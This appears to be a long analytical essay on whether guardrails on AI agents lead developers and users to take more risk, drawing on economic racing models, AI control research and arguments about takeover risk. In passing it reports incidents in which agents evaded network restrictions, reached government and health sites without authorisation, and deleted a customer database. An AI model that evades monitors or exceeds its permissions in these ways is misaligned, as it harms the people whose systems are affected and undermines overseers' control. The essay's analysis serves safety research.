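The agent studies described earlier offer only hints. In Yan's experiment, people let through a slightly larger share of overreaching actions when an AI reviewer had escalated them than when they had to approve everything themselves. Reduced vigilance could explain the difference, but so could chance, because the groups were small. The rise in pull requests among auto-mode users is consistent with risk compensation, but people could also be getting more done because the agent no longer waits for them, without being willing to take more risk.

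An experiment could separate these explanations by giving all participants the same agent and monitor in a test environment, but telling only half of them about the monitor. Within each half, only some participants would lose part of their pay if the agent did damage. Researchers would record how many tasks participants delegated, which permissions they granted and whether they caught a harmful action planted among harmless ones.

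If people who knew about the monitor delegated more even when they had to pay for damage, that would be risk compensation. It would be moral hazard if people delegated more when they didn't have to pay, whether or not they knew about the monitor. If knowing about the monitor didn't change how much people delegated but made them miss the planted action more often, the cause would be reduced vigilance.

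### The moral-hazard argument, premise by premise

Critics of guardrails could argue that companies bear only part of the losses their agents cause, that a guardrail reduces this part, and that the people who bear the rest can't see or limit the risk. On this argument, companies would use agents more, until total harm was higher than it would have been without the guardrail.

Companies often bear only part of the losses their agents cause. If an agent leaks customer records, the customers have to deal with the fraud that follows. The company may lose business and face lawsuits, which gives it some reason to be careful, but customers may never find out whose agent leaked their data.

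The claim that a guardrail lowers the company's share of the loss is more doubtful. A guardrail that prevents all kinds of harm equally leaves the share unchanged. If it cuts a $2 loss to $1, a company that bore 60 percent before still bears 60 percent. Any moral hazard was therefore there before the guardrail.

A firm's share of the losses falls if the guardrail protects the firm better than it protects other people. Suppose 1,000 tasks cause $1,000 of losses to the firm and $1,000 to outsiders. A guardrail that mainly checks whether the agent does what the firm wants might prevent 90 percent of the firm's losses but only 20 percent of the outsiders'. The firm's share then drops from 50 to 11 percent. If the firm triples its use of agents, its own losses are still only $300, but the outsiders' losses rise to $2,400. A guardrail that prevented 55 percent of both kinds of loss would stop just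 as much harm per task, but the firm would have less reason to expand, because its expected loss would be 45 cents per task instead of 10.

Moral hazard also depends on hidden behaviour. Vrolix defines it, in insurance, as the effect of cover on precautions the insurer can't observe. A car insurer can't easily tell how attentive a driver is, but agents can log every action. An insurer or a large customer could demand to see how many actions the agents attempted and whether the guardrail was running. Outsiders without a contract usually can't, and the company decides what the log contains.

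A company that bears little of the loss from its agents' mistakes may still not use them much more. If an agent does nothing useful, its owner gains little by running more of it, whoever pays for the mistakes. Managers who decide how to use agents may also know little about who is liable. Reputation can matter more than the direct loss, which may be part of why OpenAI shelved a model whose failures would have partly harmed others.

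Finally, growth due to moral hazard would have to be large enough to cancel the guardrail's benefit. If break-even growth is 4 and loss-shifting leads a company to run 50 percent more agents, total harm still falls by more than 60 percent. The moral hazard argument is strongest for guardrails that do little for outsiders, because their break-even growth is low when only outsiders' losses are counted. In the example of the firm that tripled its use, that break-even growth is 1.25.

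### What liability can fix

Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its agents cause, however careful it was. The travel agency would again bear the full $2 per task and return to 1,000 tasks. If it then installed a guardrail that halved the loss, it could reasonably expand to 1,400 tasks, as the printing firm did, because each task would cause less harm.

Under negligence rules, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts accepted a guardrail as proof of reasonable care, the company would pay nothing for the harm that the guardrail missed. It would then have a reason to install one, but no reason to limit how many tasks it gave its agents. The guardrail would create moral hazard by protecting the company from claims.

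Strict liability gives a company too little reason to prevent damage it can't pay for. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets runs an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 million in damage. The expected damage is $50,000 a year, but the firm can lose at most its $1 million, so its own expected loss is only $1,000. Compulsory insurance for the full amount would cost it about $50,000 a year before the insurer's expenses. If a guardrail cut the chance to 1 in 5,000, the fair price of that insurance would fall to $10,000, which would give the firm a strong reason to buy the guardrail.

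Insurance brings back some moral hazard, since the insurer now pays for the damage. Insurers can reduce it by leaving part of each loss with the firm, or by charging more when the logs show riskier use. Users would also have less reason to read what they approved if a developer had to compensate them for every mistake its agent made, so it may be better to leave them with part of the losses they could easily have prevented.

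Liability does less to reduce overconfidence and inattention. A firm that overestimates its guardrail will give its agents too much to do even if it has to pay for all the damage, and it may not discover its mistake until the first large claim.

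## How developers use a gain in safety, alone and in competition

An agent's developer can use a better guardrail to reduce accidents, release a more capable agent, or supervise the agent less. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, treats this as a choice between safety and usefulness. Any given set of techniques limits how much safety a developer can achieve at each level of usefulness. The best available combinations of safety and usefulness form a Pareto frontier, and a better guardrail pushes that frontier outwards, so the developer can have more of both. A larger "safety budget" instead means that the developer gives up more usefulness for safety.

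### One developer's choice

Suppose a developer decides how many hours a day its agent may run unsupervised. N hours are worth 10N − N²/2 dollars, so each additional hour is worth less than the one before. Every hour also causes r dollars of expected damage, and the developer pays for all of it. The developer does best by adding hours until the next one is worth only as much as the damage it causes, which happens when 10 − N = r. It therefore chooses N = 10 − r, and total expected damage is

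H = r × (10 − r).

| Expected damage per hour | Hours per day | Total expected damage | Developer's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 2 | $16 | $2 |
| $4 | 6 | $24 | $18 |
| $2 | 8 | $16 | $32 |
| $1 | 9 | $9 | $40.50 |

A guardrail that cut an agent's damage from $4 to $2 an hour would halve the total for a 6-hour run, from $24 to $12. But the developer responds by giving the agent more autonomy and extending the run to 8 hours, so the total falls only to $16, and the extra hours offset a third of the possible reduction. If the damage starts at $8 an hour, halving it raises the total from $16 to $24. The developer had been running such a dangerous agent for only 2 hours, which left more room to extend the run, and now runs it for 6.

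Like the printing firm in the earlier example, the developer is better off at every step, even when the total rises to $24. Redwood Research describes a similar case, the "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the values of people worried about AI risk but has to move quickly. It might believe, for instance, that a competitor one year behind would do something disastrous if it caught up. One could then define safety as the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness as the chance that nobody else causes one. By those definitions, a developer that turns part of a safety gain into usefulness may reduce the total risk.

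### Budgets, limits and outside pressure

Other developers care less about safety and make concessions to people who have influence over them. Redwood Research gives the example of employees who can threaten to quit. If the company will accept changes up to a fixed total cost, and the employees choose the changes, a better guardrail provides more safety for the same money, and none of the gain has to go toward giving agents more freedom.

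A limit on risk has the opposite effect. If a regulator capped the developer's expected damage at $16 a day, an agent that causes $4 of expected damage an hour could run for 4 hours. A guardrail that halved the hourly damage would let it run for 8 hours, so the developer would take the whole gain as usefulness and expected damage would stay at $16 a day.

Redwood Research doubts that governments will cap the risk of an AI takeover in this way. It expects companies to impose risks so high that governments would respond much more drastically if they believed the estimates. The dispute would then be about whether a company's risk assessment was accurate, not whether the limit should be 10 or 20 percent a year.

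The tradeoff model also assumes that developers choose the measures that provide the most safety for their cost. This assumption fails when developers are trying to satisfy people with other beliefs or priorities. Employees may be angry about a minor problem, outside assessors may focus on risks they can explain to their audience, and a law may require a particular countermeasure. A company under such pressure might install a guardrail because an auditor can easily confirm that it is running, even if nobody knows its miss rate on ambiguous requests. Redwood Research thinks these cases are plausibly more important than those where the assumption holds. For them, it recommends judging each measure by its political feasibility, which depends on its cost and on how easily outsiders can understand and verify it.

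### Rivals and the performance boundary

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of what happens to a safety gain when developers compete. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

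In the model, a company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system, provided that it avoids a disaster. The breakthrough makes systems safer at any given level of performance, but each company can now build a system that it would previously have considered too dangerous. This is risk compensation with an additional motive, because a more capable system helps a company beat its rivals. Modeling Cooperation notes that this response can completely erode the safety benefit, whereas it expects people's reactions to seat belts and bicycle helmets to offset only part of the benefit.

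If companies are already at the performance boundary, the point beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive, they can't use extra safety to increase performance, so risk has to fall. Suppose the agent in the earlier example couldn't usefully run for more than 6 hours a day. Cutting the damage from $8 to $4 an hour would still raise the total from $16 to $24, because the runs would lengthen from 2 hours to 6. A further cut to $2 an hour couldn't lengthen the runs, so the total would fall to $12.

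Small safety gains are therefore the most likely to be lost, since companies may use them up by speeding up before they reach full speed. A safety gain may also do the most good among developers who care least about safety, because they are already running at full speed, while developers who had been holding back have more room to speed up.

For agents, however, a guardrail may move the boundary. If a company can't run agents for longer because its staff have no time to review their actions, a guardrail that does the reviewing removes that limit. The model of Trager and colleagues does not include this possibility. Modeling Cooperation expects that some risk compensation would then occur even at the boundary, though probably less than among companies far from it.

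Risk can even end up higher than before the breakthrough, but Modeling Cooperation calls the assumptions this requires "quite restrictive" and the result highly unlikely in practice. The safety improvement must work at every level of performance, and a particular formula must determine who wins the competition. The example with the $8 agent makes an assumption similar to the first, since its guardrail works equally well however long the agent runs. A real guardrail might do worse on longer or harder tasks, which would give the developer a reason to expand less.

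### The tradeoff in equations

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give explicit equations for a related model. Each company i buys computing power and divides it between safety, X<sub>s,i</sub>, and performance, X<sub>p,i</sub>. Performance p<sub>i</sub> and safety s<sub>i</sub> are

p<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i</sub> × X<sub>p,i</sub><sup>β<sub>i</sub></sup>

s<sub>i</sub> = A<sub>i</sub> × X<sub>s,i</sub><sup>α<sub>i</sub></sup> × p<sub>i</sub><sup>−θ<sub>i</sub></sup>.

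A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β how quickly the results grow with it. The number θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The company's probability of winning is its share of total performance,

q<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub> / (p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>).

Safety s<sub>i</sub> is expressed as odds, so company i avoids causing a disaster with probability s<sub>i</sub>/(1 + s<sub>i</sub>). In the basic version, each company can cause a disaster independently, and the probability σ that nobody does is the product of these terms for all companies. If the winner's prize is worth 1, a disaster costs company i an amount d<sub>i</sub>, and computing power has a price k, the company's expected payoff is

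u<sub>i</sub> = σ × q<sub>i</sub> − (1 − σ) × d<sub>i</sub> − k × (X<sub>s,i</sub> + X<sub>p,i</sub>).

A better safety technique raises A. If A doubles and safety spending stays the same, performance would have to double to cancel the gain in safety when θ is 1, but rise by only 41 percent when θ is 2.

Jensen and colleagues use the equations to study the price of computing power, but they also show how companies would respond to a better safety technique. Take two identical companies with α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1, and suppose that a disaster costs them only the prize (d = 0). When each company does the best it can given what the other does, the equations reduce to

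s² × (s − 1) = 2 × (A/B)².

If s starts at 4, each company has an 80 percent chance of causing no disaster, and the overall risk is 36 percent. Doubling A would raise s to 8 and lower the risk to 21 percent if neither company changed its spending. But both companies respond by cutting their safety spending by about 19 percent and raising their performance spending by about 38 percent. In the new equilibrium, s is only about 6.1 and the risk is 26 percent, so the companies have used up a third of the gain. Each still has a 50 percent chance of winning.

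### What Gan's racing model adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between three AI labs. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout the race. It spends another 5 percent on safety and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three have at stake, while finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

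In the baseline, labs devote 50 percent of their computing power to capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The duration and the risk are judgements, not measurements, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of competition so that labs choose the 50 percent share. Because this assumes that labs race this hard, the model can show only what would follow if they did.

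Delay gives safety research time to catch up, so a lab has some reason to slow down. But it considers only the third of the added danger that it bears itself, and it could lose the prize by waiting another month. Gan calculates that a racing lab would accept a month of delay only if that month reduced the danger 33 times as much as labs under a common rule would require.

Gan then varies how much knowledge each month of safety research produces.

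| Productivity of safety research | Risk at unchanged pace | Capability share labs choose | Risk at the chosen pace | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 33% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

When safety research is 1.25 times as productive, labs speed up because less danger remains for another month of delay to remove, and they lose about a quarter of the gain. The last row resembles the performance boundary in the model of Trager and colleagues. Labs can't go above 95 percent, because the other 5 percent goes to safety, and they lose a slightly smaller share of the gain than in the row above. Here, though, labs lose the least from the smallest gain in the table.

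Labs also speed up when safety research becomes less productive. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, they again choose 95 percent, and the risk is 89 percent. Waiting achieves so little that they have little reason to do it. People who compensate for risk would slow down when an activity became more dangerous, so Gan's labs are responding to how much delay would reduce the risk, not simply to how safe they feel.

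In Gan's model, requiring every lab to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety reduces the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent. If a common rule also set the pace of research, the risk would be 4.1 percent. Without that second rule, labs put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, which leaves no computing power to serve customers. They can do this only because the model leaves customer revenue out of their objective. Labs that need the revenue would probably speed up less.

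Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies committed to internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, each lab still gains as much from speed as before, so the accord doesn't slow the race. The audits could still lower the risk by getting labs to do more or better safety research, but Gan doesn't estimate how well they would work.

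All these figures are illustrative. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a racing lab's threshold for accepting delay is 6.9 times that of a common rule, instead of 33 times. The model covers the pace of research and doesn't include guardrails on agents. A lab might use a guardrail to let its own agents run experiments overnight, which would speed up capability research directly. Gan's estimate that labs lose a quarter to a third of a safety gain therefore can't be used to estimate the growth that a guardrail would cause.

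### Less danger or faster safety progress

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that how developers respond to a safety gain depends on the kind of gain. In their model, two companies advance their AI while a safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, where 1 is the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits. The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing with the threshold.

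In the simplest version, the danger has a constant rate λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate b.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(a − b), the companies can't sustain pacing.
- If λ is above (1 − g)a, racing at all times is not an equilibrium, but pacing is.
- In between, both are equilibria, and what each company does depends on what it expects from the other.

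With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the danger λ is 1.2 and the companies pace themselves from the start, so there is no risk. A new safeguard then cuts λ to 0.4. Pacing breaks down, the companies race, and a disaster becomes practically certain if they never stop. If safety progress g had also sped up from 0.5 to 0.9, the limits would have fallen to 0.1 and 0.2, and the companies could have kept pacing even with λ at 0.4.

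A guardrail could count as either kind of gain. One that limits the damage from poorly understood agents lowers λ, while steadily improving guardrails so that they stay as capable as the agents they check is closer to raising g. The tipping point in the example is so sharp because developers in the model know exactly where the threshold is and face no danger below it. Real developers can't be sure of either. Still, Fudenberg and Koh give a reason to care more about whether guardrails keep up with agents than about how much a single guardrail reduces the danger today.

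### A laboratory race

All of these models assume that companies calculate carefully. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead had pairs of people play a simplified race. In each round, players chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and earned them more. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

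The researchers found no significant difference in how often players with the 60 percent maximum and those with the 90 percent maximum chose unsafe development. If lower risk made players bolder, the 60 percent group should have chosen it more often. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers had not planned these last two analyses in advance, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

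The experiment is weak evidence about how AI companies behave, and the risk in it fell only on the player who took it. But if developers behave similarly, a guardrail may affect a race more by helping its owner get ahead than by making the owner feel safe. That lead would push the others to cut corners on safety.

### When only cautious developers adopt a safeguard

The concern so far has been that all developers speed up when they all have access to a safety gain. If a safeguard slows development and nobody is required to use it, cautious developers who adopt it could instead fall behind reckless ones who don't. The gap may then grow, because a developer with more capable AI attracts more investment and can use that AI to improve the next version.

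Jensen and colleagues also consider the case in which only the developer that wins the race can cause a disaster. Suppose a cautious developer would cause one with a probability of 2 percent if it won, and a reckless developer with a probability of 10 percent. If each has an even chance of winning, the overall risk is 6 percent. If the cautious developer then adopts a safeguard that halves its risk to 1 percent but slows it down, so that its chance of winning drops to 30 percent, the overall risk rises to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10, or 7.3 percent. The safeguard reduces the overall risk only if the cautious developer's chance of winning stays above about 44 percent.

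But rivals might also slow down. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, reports that if one company credibly commits to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too. In the model, competitors have less need to hurry when a rival is going slowly, and a disaster would hurt them as well.

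The commitment has to be credible, and even then the response may be modest. When one of Gan's three labs cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. Overall risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the same restraint would achieve if it were a rule for all three. For small changes, Gan finds that rivals may slow down, speed up or not react, depending on the size of the prize. Helping a cautious developer keep up doesn't reliably reduce risk either. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a company that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely.

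These results may explain why companies sometimes ask for rules that would bind them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that as the number of competing companies grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Beyond a certain number, companies keep racing even though each would expect to be worse off for reaching the goal, because they would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway. A rule that makes every company adopt a safeguard removes the disadvantage of adopting it first.

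### When a guardrail is a cost and when it is a selling point

Uneven adoption is a problem only if a guardrail puts the company using it at a disadvantage. In the equations of Jensen and colleagues, a high θ means a large "safety tax", so a company that wants a safe system has to give up a lot of performance. The tax can be low or even negative if customers reject unsafe products. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that drives well most of the time but isn't safe.

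A guardrail is mainly a drawback if the agent previously ran without checks, because it adds delay, computing expenses and false alarms. It is also a drawback if it mostly protects outsiders, because customers won't pay much to prevent harm they don't suffer. It becomes a selling point when it saves customers work, as auto mode does by answering permission prompts, or when it prevents losses they would otherwise bear and they can tell that it works.

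If a developer earns $40 a month per customer and a guardrail would reduce that to $36, the developer needs 11 percent more customers to earn the same total. A guardrail that lets hesitant companies use the agent for the first time could easily bring in that many. One that only reduces leaks of other people's data might bring in none, and the developer would then adopt it only out of caution or because of legal or public pressure.

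A guardrail that sells well will spread to reckless developers too, which solves the problem of uneven adoption. But it sells well largely because it lets customers use agents more, so it is also the kind most likely to increase total agency. An unprofitable guardrail is less likely to do this, but a developer has little reason to install it if its rivals don't.

Both effects can also apply to the same product. Jensen and colleagues distinguish investing in a better self-driving car from deciding to allow it on city streets as well as highways. Buyers may demand that the investment make the car safer, but city streets are harder, so allowing the car on them raises the cost of keeping it equally safe. Giving an agent wider permissions is like allowing the car on city streets. A developer may gain customers by adding a guardrail, then gain more by letting the agent into systems where the guardrail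 misses more problems.

Developers also run agents in their own research departments, where there are no customers to attract and a guardrail is useful only if it saves staff time or prevents accidents that would hurt the developer. Otherwise, a developer in a close race has a reason to switch it off, even while selling the same guardrail to others.

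## The argument that guardrails make the first serious failure worse

A guardrail might do harm by working well for a few years. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (2024) that a measure that only postpones an AI disaster makes it worse, because AI grows more powerful in the meantime. The argument does not depend on careless users or rival developers, although both would strengthen it.

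### The doomed climber

Suppose a rock climber is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to help her climb higher. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but with the chalk she will fall from much higher and may die, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

This simple version takes it as certain that she will fall, that a higher fall is worse, and that chalk leads to a higher fall. But if the ground has spikes in some places and pillows in others, a high fall could turn out better than a low one. Chalk is still a bad idea if higher falls do more damage on average. Cappelen and colleagues therefore state their main version in terms of expected damage, though they still assume that failure is certain. For AI, they suggest counting any event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths as a failure. The last column of the table applies their premises to guardrails.

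| Premise | Climber | AI in general | Agents with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure will come | She will fall | A safety failure will occur | Guarded agents will eventually cause a serious failure |
| More power makes it worse | The higher her expected position at the first fall, the worse the expected outcome | The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome | The first serious failure is worse if agents are more capable, have wider permissions or are more numerous |
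| Safety raises the power at first failure | Chalk raises her expected height at the first fall | Safety measures raise AI's expected power at its first failure | Guardrails let agents gain more capability, permissions and numbers before the first serious failure |

If all this is true, and people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, then nobody should provide the chalk or the safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to say which premise is false. They don't apply the argument to every precaution, since a door lock doesn't help create more dangerous burglars. A guardrail that leads people to give agents more access is more like the chalk.

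### Where guardrails differ from chalk

The argument applies differently to each of the three parts of an agent's "power". Capability mostly grows with time, as developers release better models, so if a guardrail delays the first serious failure, the agent that fails will be more capable. Permissions can grow because of the guardrail itself, for example when a company starts letting a guarded agent make payments. Having more agents makes a single failure bigger only if many of them fail together, perhaps because they share a flaw. If they fail independently, there are more failures and the first one comes sooner.

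This effect on timing can undercut the argument. Suppose unguarded agents would cause a serious failure every two years on average, and a guardrail prevents 90 percent of these failures. If people use agents as much as before, the average wait becomes 20 years, which leaves a lot of time for agents to become more capable. If people use agents three times as much, the wait is less than 7 years, and at 10 times as much it is back to two years. At 20 times as much, it is one year, so the agents that fail are probably less capable than they would have been without the guardrail, although many more agents would be in use.

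A guardrail can delay damage and also limit it, whereas chalk does nothing to soften a fall. Suppose an unguarded agent would delete 1,000 customer records before anyone noticed. With a guardrail, the company gives the agent access to five times as many records, but a run-level monitor stops it after 200 deletions.

Cappelen and colleagues accept this possibility. If the rock had easy handles, the climber would be less likely to fall and could grab one on the way down, so climbing with them "could be a great idea" even if she got higher. A guardrail works like the handles for harms it can recognise and like the chalk for harms it can't.

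### Can safety outpace danger?

Cappelen and colleagues think it is no answer to say that better safety measures mean fewer disasters, because fewer disasters mean a longer wait for the next one, which makes it worse. An optimist has to claim that safety improves faster than danger grows. Suppose the chance of a serious failure is 5 percent this year and halves every year. The chance that one ever happens is about 10 percent, compared with 92 percent over 50 years if the yearly chance stayed at 5 percent. But if the damage from a failure grew tenfold every year, the expected damage would still grow fivefold each year.

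Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up with the growing danger from AI. Safety depends on people, rules and devices that are never fully reliable, and it requires a precision that destruction does not. Using AI to improve safety might not help enough either. Even if safety and danger grew equally fast, chance fluctuations would sometimes put danger ahead, and the later such a lapse came, the more damage it would do.

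In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around network restrictions and reached an outside service. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitor detected this about 15 minutes later and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Most of the delay came after the human review began, so a more accurate monitor would have made little difference.

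These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that a catastrophe is certain, and the argument is much weaker if it isn't. If a guardrail cut the chance of ever having a serious failure from 40 to 20 percent, it would be worth having unless it made the failure more than twice as bad.

In later work, two of the three philosophers leave more room for success. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse how humanity might survive powerful AI, for example because technical progress stalls, AI shares human values, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Replying to critics, they add that well-behaved AIs might restrain the others, which is roughly what a guardrail is for. But they warn that the safe AIs may be less capable than those they must restrain.

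### Limiting the damage

Someone who expects failures can still try to make them less severe. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral drug if an AI is about to infect someone. They doubt that such measures could contain a final catastrophe, because undoing damage is harder than causing it, just as cancelling a ripple in a pond takes much finer control than making one by throwing in a rock.

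They also worry that mitigation could spread failures over a wider range of dates, which would raise the average damage if each year of delay adds more damage than the last. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8, the average date is still year 5, but the average damage is (4 + 64)/2, or 34.

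A firm limit on damage changes this result. If a spending cap kept the damage to 20 units, the average for years 2 and 8 would be (4 + 20)/2, or 12. Backups can restore deleted files without fine control, though they can't recall data an agent has leaked. Greater capability therefore need not make a failure much worse if operators keep their limits in place. If they lift the limits because the guardrail seems to work, the argument applies again.

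### Why the first failure may not matter most

Making the first failure as small as possible can be the wrong aim. In another example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times as deadly, but 2,000 more people survive. So even if safety makes the first failure worse, it does not have to make the overall outcome worse.

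Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be sure later AI disasters will happen whether or not earlier ones do. The loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Preventing small disasters could also make a final catastrophe come sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more funding.

Others might hope that people would learn more from a serious first failure than from a slight one. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn fast enough, and they think that if safety measures make one failure worse, they make the next one worse too.

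The benefits of AI may also outweigh even a very bad failure. Cappelen and colleagues find this argument too speculative when the failure could end humanity, but they accept the same reasoning for aviation. Maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and deadlier crashes, but air travel is still worth it. Losing a company's database is much closer to a plane crash than to human extinction, so the owner of an agent that might delete one can reasonably weigh the benefits against the losses.

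### Would people have held back?

The claim that safety measures make AI systems more powerful by the time of the first serious failure depends on what people would do without those measures. Nielsen (2025) supports the claim in *ASI existential risk* by arguing that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, gives a possible mechanism. Some safety problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and policymakers understand them and are unlikely to allow deployment until they seem solved. Solving these problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on obscure ones. A guardrail against deletions and data leaks solves some of agents' most legible problems.

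A commenter on Wei Dai's essay doubted that visible problems stop anyone. About a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. On LessWrong, an online forum, a reader of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues conceded that the argument applied to their own alignment proposals, but added that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising method. If so, withholding safety measures wouldn't keep developers from building more powerful systems. Another reader objected that the paper overlooks a pause in AI development, the main safety measure that some of the most worried people want, which would stop systems from becoming more powerful.

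Whether guardrails hasten the deployment of agents varies by company. Many firms already run agents despite security concerns, so a guardrail can't hasten their decision to deploy, though it may lead them to widen the agents' permissions. OpenAI, however, shelved a model it couldn't control well enough.

### Rare harms outside the guardrail's coverage

Suppose a company's agents cause 100 small accidents a year, at $10,000 each, and have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a very large loss. A guardrail prevents 90 percent of the small accidents but can't detect the large loss, perhaps because it comes from thousands of actions that each look harmless. The company then triples its use of agents. Small accidents fall from 100 to 30 a year, but the yearly chance of the large loss rises to 3 in 1,000.

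| Size of the large loss | Expected yearly loss before | Expected yearly loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.1 million | $0.6 million | Falls by 45% |
| $350 million | $1.35 million | $1.35 million | None |
| $1 billion | $2 million | $3.3 million | Rises by 65% |

If S is the original expected yearly loss from small accidents and L is the original expected yearly loss from the large one, the total changes from S + L to 0.3S + 3L. The total rises if L is more than 35 percent of S. Wider permissions could also make the large loss bigger. If they doubled it, the new total would be 0.3S + 6L, and the total would rise if L were more than 14 percent of S. In the example, that would be a large loss of more than $140 million before the doubling.

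This problem differs from the climber's. The large loss comes sooner on average because the company takes the risk three times as often. Expected harm can therefore rise even if failure isn't certain and agents never become more capable.

The company couldn't see any of this in its accident record. In every row of the table, small accidents fall by 70 percent, and the company has a 97 percent chance of avoiding the large loss for the next ten years. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a follow-up to Wei Dai's essay, warns that it is very risky for decision-makers to base deployment only on the safety problems they can see.

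### Lost warnings

Small accidents can also make people more careful before a large one happens. *AI control may increase existential risk*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that AI control could remove this warning. AI control means measures that stop AI from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. The essay argues that most of the takeover attempts these measures stop would fail anyway, because governments and other institutions would defeat them. Those failed attempts would cause moderately large accidents, which might prompt humanity to act. If AI control prevents them, people might get no effective warning until an AI is powerful enough to take over.

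In the discussion below the essay, its author compares this to a dam that holds back the floods expected every one, five or ten years, but not those expected every 50. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the large flood does more damage. The essay exempts methods of confining AI that rest on formal proofs or theory, because they have a better chance of working on more powerful systems.

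One commenter thought existing houses should not be left unprotected just because other people might build more. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne avoid this problem by proposing only that people use accidents, when they happen, to win support for a ban on AI development. They oppose causing or allowing accidents. They also point out that AI becomes harder to get rid of as it spreads through the economy, so a late warning may be less useful.

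Small failures do sometimes lead to more caution. TechTarget's *3 enterprise AI horror stories for CISOs from 2025* (2025) reports that a coding agent from the company Replit erased a customer's entire database in July 2025, when it was supposed to change nothing. Replit's chief executive then said the company had added safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites, according to Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The OpenAI incidents did not appear to have exposed any nonpublic information.

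But Replit responded by making its agent safer, not by withdrawing it. If companies usually respond to small accidents this way, a company that installs guardrails early loses less by missing the warning than the dam comparison suggests, because the warning would have led it to add guardrails anyway.

### What blocked attempts can teach

A guardrail can record every attempt it blocks, and people can learn from the records. A reply to *AI control may increase existential risk* argues that people are more likely to find evidence of misbehaviour if they look for it. Some dangerous acts, such as sabotaging a developer's own research, might never become visible outside the company.

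OpenAI's experience gives this some support. Mediafax reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June 2026, and that OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August during a review of its models' activity. People may learn nothing from even a successful intrusion if there are no records to review.

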